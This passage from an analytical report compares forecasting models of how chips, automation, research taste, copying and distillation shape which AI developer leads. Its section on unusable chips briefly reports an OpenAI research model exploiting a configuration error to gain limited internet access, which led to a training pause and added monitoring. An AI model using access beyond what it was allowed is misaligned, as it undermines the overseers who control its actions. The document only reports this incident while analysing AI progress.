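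Kokotajlo and Lifland have since pushed back their dates. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* records changes in May 2025 that lengthened Lifland's timelines somewhat. A July update moved the median date for a superhuman coder 1.5 years later. After a detailed public critique of the forecasting model, they admitted some mistakes and paid the critic $500. They still considered a superhuman coder in 2027 a serious possibility.

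A new model released in December 2025 moved the forecasters' median date for full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before that point. The revision therefore weakens the early multipliers more than those for superhuman researchers.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's new model simulates a single developer, so comparing rivals requires running it separately for each one. It calculates research speed from chips, labour and taste instead of assigning a multiplier to each milestone. Its simplified form has four equations.

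*Coding labour* combines the work of AI systems and people:

L = [f × a^ρ + (1 − f) × h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here f is the share of coding tasks that AI can do, and a and h are the amounts of AI and human labour on each task. With ρ at about −2, plenty of labour on one task does little to make up for a shortage on another. If AI does 90% of the tasks with unlimited labour, the human coders can all move to the remaining 10%, and coding labour rises to 32 times its original level. The share f follows an S-shaped curve as AI improves. By default the curve levels off at 105%, so that AI can reach 100% and replace the human coders entirely.

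*Experiment throughput* combines coding labour with experiment compute E:

X = [w × (E^0.65)^ρ + (1 − w) × (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight w sets the importance of compute, and ρ is now −0.15, which makes labour and compute slight complements. The default exponents for diminishing returns are 0.5 for labour and 0.65 for compute.

*Research effort* is throughput multiplied by research taste, T × X.

*Software efficiency*, S, grows at a rate proportional to T × X × S^(−β), where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

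Suppose two developers have fully automated coding with the same AI system, and one has ten times the chips. With ten times the coding labour and experiment compute, the leader multiplies the labour term by 10^0.5, or about 3.2, and the compute term by 10^0.65, or about 4.5. The formula is a kind of average, so throughput rises by a factor between 3.2 and 4.5, whatever the values of w and ρ. Both developers have the same taste, so the leader's software improves 3.2 to 4.5 times as fast while their software is equally good.

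If people still did all the coding and both developers had the same staff, ten times the chips would raise only the compute term. With equal weights, throughput would roughly double. In this model, then, a difference in chips matters about twice as much once coding is automated.

If a doubling of software efficiency raises taste by more than it raises the difficulty of new ideas, research speeds up even with fixed chips. The AI Futures Project calls this a *taste-only singularity*. As in Davidson and Houlden's model, the leader's speed advantage grows as it moves ahead if this condition holds and shrinks if it doesn't. The project's simulations range from an acceleration that reaches superintelligence within months to one that fades until the developer gets more compute.

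Lifland thinks takeoff could be somewhat faster than the model predicts, partly because a laboratory with plentiful AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. If he is right, the throughput equation overstates how much a shortage of experiment compute slows a follower.

### METR's model with human bottlenecks

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing just one of them can move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. That sensitivity is one reason Kwa built a version with eight. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, gives the growth rate of software efficiency as:

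(L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

L is now human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of all research tasks that AI can do. As AI improves, f approaches 100% but never reaches it. Kwa assumes that AI never holds up the human work and that extra work on one task can't replace work on another, so the factor 1/(1 − f) is the minimum speed-up in Davidson's formula for partial automation. With 90% of tasks automated, effective labour is 10 times its original level, compared with 32 times in the AI Futures Model's equation for coding.

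Under this assumption, the number of researcher copies drops out of the calculation, because running more copies on an automated task has no effect. Extra chips still help through C^ζ. They also raise f by letting the developer train a more capable AI that can do more of the tasks.

Kwa lets ζ range from about 0.52 to 0.88, so a leader with ten times the chips and the same software, staff and share of automated tasks would be 3.3 to 7.6 times as fast as a follower. When AI already does nearly all tasks, the leader's larger training runs would also reduce the remaining human work by a factor of 1.7 to 4.6. With both effects, the leader would be roughly 4 to 9 times as fast.

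Kwa finds that the relative importance of labour and compute hardly changes the date at which AI does 99% of the research, with a median of mid-2032, because both inputs grow quickly. Their relative importance does make a large difference between rivals with equal staff but unequal chips, as the range from 4 to 9 shows.

According to METR, Lifland treated labour and compute as slight complements because an elasticity of substitution of 1 would let a developer with a fixed staff progress without limit given enough chips. Kwa finds such progress less implausible, and notes that the ratio of effective labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period he models.

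### GATE and the wider economy

*GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) models a whole economy. According to Epoch AI, investment in the model pays for the computation to train and run AI, AI takes over more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. GATE could help estimate how many chips the world will buy, but it doesn't estimate how fast one laboratory moves relative to another. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the assumptions and considers the exact numbers unreliable.

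Kokotajlo and Lifland object that money drives software research in GATE, whereas in a laboratory better software would immediately provide more and better AI researchers. They also think GATE's default limit on software efficiency, 10,000 times today's level, is far too low. The corresponding limit in Davidson's 2023 model is a trillion. Both of GATE's choices weaken the feedback that would let a leader speed up on its existing chips.

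### What OpenBrain's extra chips would be worth

The table checks the gap in *AI 2027* against the models that include research speed. It compares two developers with equally good software. For Kokotajlo and Lifland, it combines their guesses that having a tenth of the compute cuts the speed of progress to 40% and that having 30 times as many researchers triples it. For METR, it assumes that AI already does nearly all research tasks.

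| Leader's chips relative to follower's | Kokotajlo and Lifland | AI Futures Model | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.6 | 1.4–1.6 | 1.5–1.9 |
| 5 times | 3.2 | 2.2–2.8 | 2.6–4.7 |
| 10 times | 5.3 | 3.2–4.5 | 3.9–9.1 |

With half as many chips as OpenBrain and equally good AI, DeepCent would work at 51% to 71% of OpenBrain's pace. The scenario's "half the pace" is just below this range, so the chip shortage alone could almost explain it. But DeepCent also has weaker AI. If the multipliers of 10 and 25 are defined as in the appendix, the two disadvantages together would reduce DeepCent to 20% to 29% of OpenBrain's speed.

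Some of these estimates may exaggerate the value of chips. In a Twitter poll that Kokotajlo and Lifland cite, 185 respondents estimated how much faster they would go with ten times the compute, and the median answer was a speedup of between 1.2 and 2 times. But that question concerned human researchers, who can't use extra chips to add colleagues.

In the scenario, the American government has a plan to widen the gap by seizing the data centres of OpenBrain's domestic competitors, which would raise the company's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. By the same estimates, 2.5 times the chips would make OpenBrain's research 1.6 to 2.4 times as fast, if it could use the seized chips as effectively as its own.

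Stealing a model could help about as much. Suppose DeepCent's own AI matched an early version of OpenBrain's Agent-1, which made research 1.5 times as fast. Replacing it with Agent-2, which made OpenBrain's research three times as fast, would roughly double DeepCent's research speed without any more chips.

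## Other causes of one developer being ahead

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has twice as many chips as DeepCent, which should make its research 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. Its better AI makes its research 2.5 times as fast, so chips are the smaller cause of its lead. Real developers also differ in when they automate research, how good their algorithms and researchers are, how many of their chips go to research, and what they are free to do.

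### What the other causes are worth

An earlier start on automation could outweigh a very large difference in chips. By Davidson and Houlden's median values, full automation makes software progress 8 times as fast, while ten times the experiment compute makes it only about twice as fast if people still do the research. The first developer to automate would therefore make software progress about four times as fast as a rival with ten times its chips and no automated researchers, as long as it had enough chips to run its automated researchers. This advantage ends when the rival automates too.

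Better algorithms work like extra chips if they save compute on both experiments and copies. How long the advantage lasts depends on secrecy. If software efficiency triples every year and a rival learns each new method four months after the leader does, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as the rival's, a small advantage compared with having ten times as many chips.

Research taste may matter more. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 4.8 needed about 2.7 times as much experiment time as Opus 5.5 to get the same result. If that ratio held for all of a laboratory's research, the exponents in the AI Futures Model imply that a rival with the weaker model would need 4.6 to 7.3 times as many chips to keep up.

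Among the leading American developers, the choice of what to work on seems to have mattered more than the number of chips. Anthropic had fewer chips than OpenAI, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) dates the current era of AI agents from the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It credits Anthropic's focus on the software that turns a model into an agent, at a time when OpenAI was also working on projects such as web browsers. Google DeepMind had roughly as many chips as OpenAI, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged it behind both companies in coding with agents.

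These companies' stocks of chips differ by less than a factor of three. In Davidson and Houlden's model, a threefold difference makes research only about 1.4 times as fast when human staffs are equal, so other causes could put a company with fewer chips ahead.

A leader can also widen the gap by devoting a larger share of its chips to research than a follower does. In Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips*, Justin Lin, who leads the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, says that serving customers takes up most of his company's resources. If a leader has ten times as many chips as a follower and devotes twice the share to research, it has 20 times as many chips for research.

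A laboratory also has to decide which research directions get its chips. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that this will remain a matter of bureaucracy and office politics, which would be much harder to automate than coding. A laboratory that chose badly could waste much of its advantage in chips.

### How followers catch up in software

A follower can copy a method but has to buy or rent every chip it uses. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that copying narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

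Developers that are behind can learn most easily from what the leader publishes or shows to be possible. A small academic team with limited information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several rivals built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

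Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that open publication lets Chinese laboratories work close to the frontier despite having too few chips. But the leading developers read the same papers, and Mint reports that Western researchers have adopted some of DeepSeek's techniques.

Researchers who change jobs also carry knowledge in both directions. Epoch AI expects richer companies to gain more from this because they pay more. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

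*Distillation* here means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot denies that distillation explains its Kimi K3 model's performance and credits its own changes to the architecture.

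Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons. Small models also learn less from distillation. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, scores 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scores 62.1% and a 1.5-billion-parameter one 33.8%. A follower still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well on many kinds of task.

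A follower that stole the weights of the leader's model (its learned numbers) could run AI researchers as good as the leader's on its own chips, as in *AI 2027*. It would fall behind again when the leader produced its next model. If the leader had trained the stolen model on its own code and research notes, the theft might also reveal the leader's methods, much as hiring its research staff would.

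### What remains when software is equal

If followers can copy everything except chips, chips are the main difference left between developers. Automation strengthens this argument because it turns research talent into software. Today a company can stay ahead by employing people with unusually good research taste. In a fully automated laboratory, that taste would be in the model's weights, and any rival with the same weights would have it too.

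Very fast copying of the leader's methods would remove some of the benefit of having more chips. A leader with ten times the chips might find new methods several times as fast, but if the follower could use each one immediately, the two developers' software would improve at the same rate. The leader could still train larger models and run more copies of them. Compute therefore has the most effect on relative research speed when followers can copy the leader's existing software but can't keep up with its new discoveries.

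### The present gap as a partial test

Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) combined. Both Chinese companies release *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. If compute determined who was ahead and copying didn't matter, such developers should be falling further behind.

The best open-weight models have stayed fairly close to the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An October 2025 estimate, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, was around three months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

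Under the formulas of Davidson and Houlden and of Greenblatt, a leader with ten times a follower's compute and equal human staff should improve its software 2 to 2.8 times as fast. A follower at half the leader's pace would fall another six months behind every year. According to the newsletter Interconnects, however, the gap between open and closed models has stayed at roughly three to seven months since R1 came out in January 2025.

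Copying would explain why the gap has stayed so steady. The tendency of ideas to get harder to find would also explain it, if both sides' compute grew at the same percentage rate. Epoch AI leans towards an explanation of this kind, guessing that the capabilities gap has changed little because the compute gap has changed little. We can't tell from the lag alone which explanation is right.

Four months may also be too low an estimate of the gap. On Epoch AI's tests of cyber capabilities, the best open model was six to seven months behind in October 2026. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as long as public benchmarks suggest. Leaders also hold models back before release, so a follower that releases its models sooner after training is further behind in research than the release dates suggest. GPT-4, for example, came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training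 it.

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. They conclude that this time halves with each era. It was 8.5 months in the reasoning era. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and the later followers had a smaller gap to close. Open models started 35.8 points behind in the first era and 12.1 in the second. A developer that catches up with the first model of an era can still trail the leaders, since OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average in the agentic era. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 can score higher on their benchmarks.

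### What Chinese developers say about chips

Chinese developers are less optimistic than these comparisons suggest. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, said that the gap with the United States may be widening. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking companies like OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. He estimates that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much compute, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Mint cites an estimate by the bank UBS that China's leading internet companies made about a tenth as much capital investment as their American peers in 2025.

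Tang and Lin may have wanted to argue for more chips, but Z.ai had just sold shares to the public, so it had little reason to exaggerate its weakness. Shortages have also affected customers. In April, Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) described major developers and cloud companies limiting access and raising prices.

By November 2026, American developers had improved their safeguards against distillation, which made their models harder to copy. Compute also became harder to get on 19 November, when a US rule began to require licences for renting Chinese companies large amounts of advanced computing power in overseas data centres. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s.

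The Business Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies, reports that the safeguards have already helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. It has also started distilling from Google's and Meta's models, because OpenAI and Anthropic have made theirs harder to use. A developer's safeguards are therefore of limited use while rivals can still copy another model of similar quality.

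If these accounts are accurate, Chinese developers depended on both distillation and rented American chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says their lag could grow to as much as nine months. Such an increase would show that the measures work together, but not how much of it came from the loss of chips. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the head of a research firm expects the restrictions to speed up the adoption of Chinese chips, which could weaken the restrictions' effect in the long run.

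### Why automated research may be different

All of this evidence comes from companies whose researchers are mostly human, so extra chips gave them more experiments but few extra researchers. After full automation, extra chips would provide both, so the same difference in chips would probably produce a larger lag than it does now. Epoch AI likewise expects that leaders could widen the gap in capabilities by running more of the best AI researchers, even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

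Secrets would also become more valuable. If automation made software progress 8 times as fast, a four-month delay in copying would leave the leader's software about 19 times as efficient as the follower's, instead of 1.4 times. The follower could avoid this only by copying much faster. Its own AI systems could help it reconstruct the leader's methods, but using many of them would still require training a new model.

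Automation might also change how competitors copy the leader. A leader that earned enough from older models could keep its best one for internal research, which would prevent competitors from distilling it or seeing what is possible. Fewer people would know the methods well enough to take them to another company. But the weights would become a more valuable target for theft, because they would contain the skills of the whole automated staff.

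### Chips that a developer may not use

A developer with plenty of chips may still be unable to run its best models as researchers. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI's chips added nothing to its workforce of frontier-model researchers.

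The chips could still do other work during a pause. OpenAI continued training and testing on a smaller scale during a two-week pause in August, according to Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. Researchers can also switch to other models, as OpenAI's researchers did when the company restricted Astra. A fully automated laboratory would lose more by switching to a model with worse research taste, because that model would do all of its research.

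Eleven days is about 3% of a year, so a pause of this length hardly changes relative speed. Assuming full automation and Davidson and Houlden's median values, a leader would have to stop for about a third of the time to cancel out the advantage of twice the chips, and about three quarters of the time to cancel out ten times the chips. But a short pause loses more progress as research gets faster. A laboratory working at 8 times the human pace would lose as much progress in 11 days as human researchers would make in about three months.

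Safeguards can also take up chips permanently. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much compute as the models it monitors. If a fixed number of chips had to run both, the company could run only 83% as many copies of its models, which would do 91% as much work at λ = 0.5. A rival that skipped the monitoring would avoid that loss but risk incidents like OpenAI's.

### The two opposed cases

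Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay on followers, considers compute the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. His best argument is that every other advantage is easier to copy or buy. Followers do invent important methods, but richer companies can adopt them, test them at larger scale and hire their inventors. Davidson's view that progress after full automation is roughly linear in compute supports this, since chips would then run both the researchers and their experiments. On this view, better AI researchers come partly from having more chips, because larger training runs help produce them.

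Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast supports the opposite case, since OpenBrain's progress multiplier rises almost entirely because its AI researchers get better. Frontier rivals' chip stocks usually differ by only a factor of a few, and the parallelisation penalty makes the resulting difference in speed smaller still. If AI researchers can improve as much as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect, a developer that reaches the next level first could be far ahead of one with several times its chips. Cloutier and colleagues doubt that such a lead would last, since "nothing stays secret forever", but they base this on human-led research.

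The two sides disagree partly about how much of an AI researcher's quality comes from the compute used to train it, which Davidson's own estimates leave uncertain. If most of it does, a developer with better AI researchers is ahead largely because it used more chips earlier. If it comes mostly from new methods, a trailing developer with fewer chips could take the lead by finding such a method first and keeping it secret.
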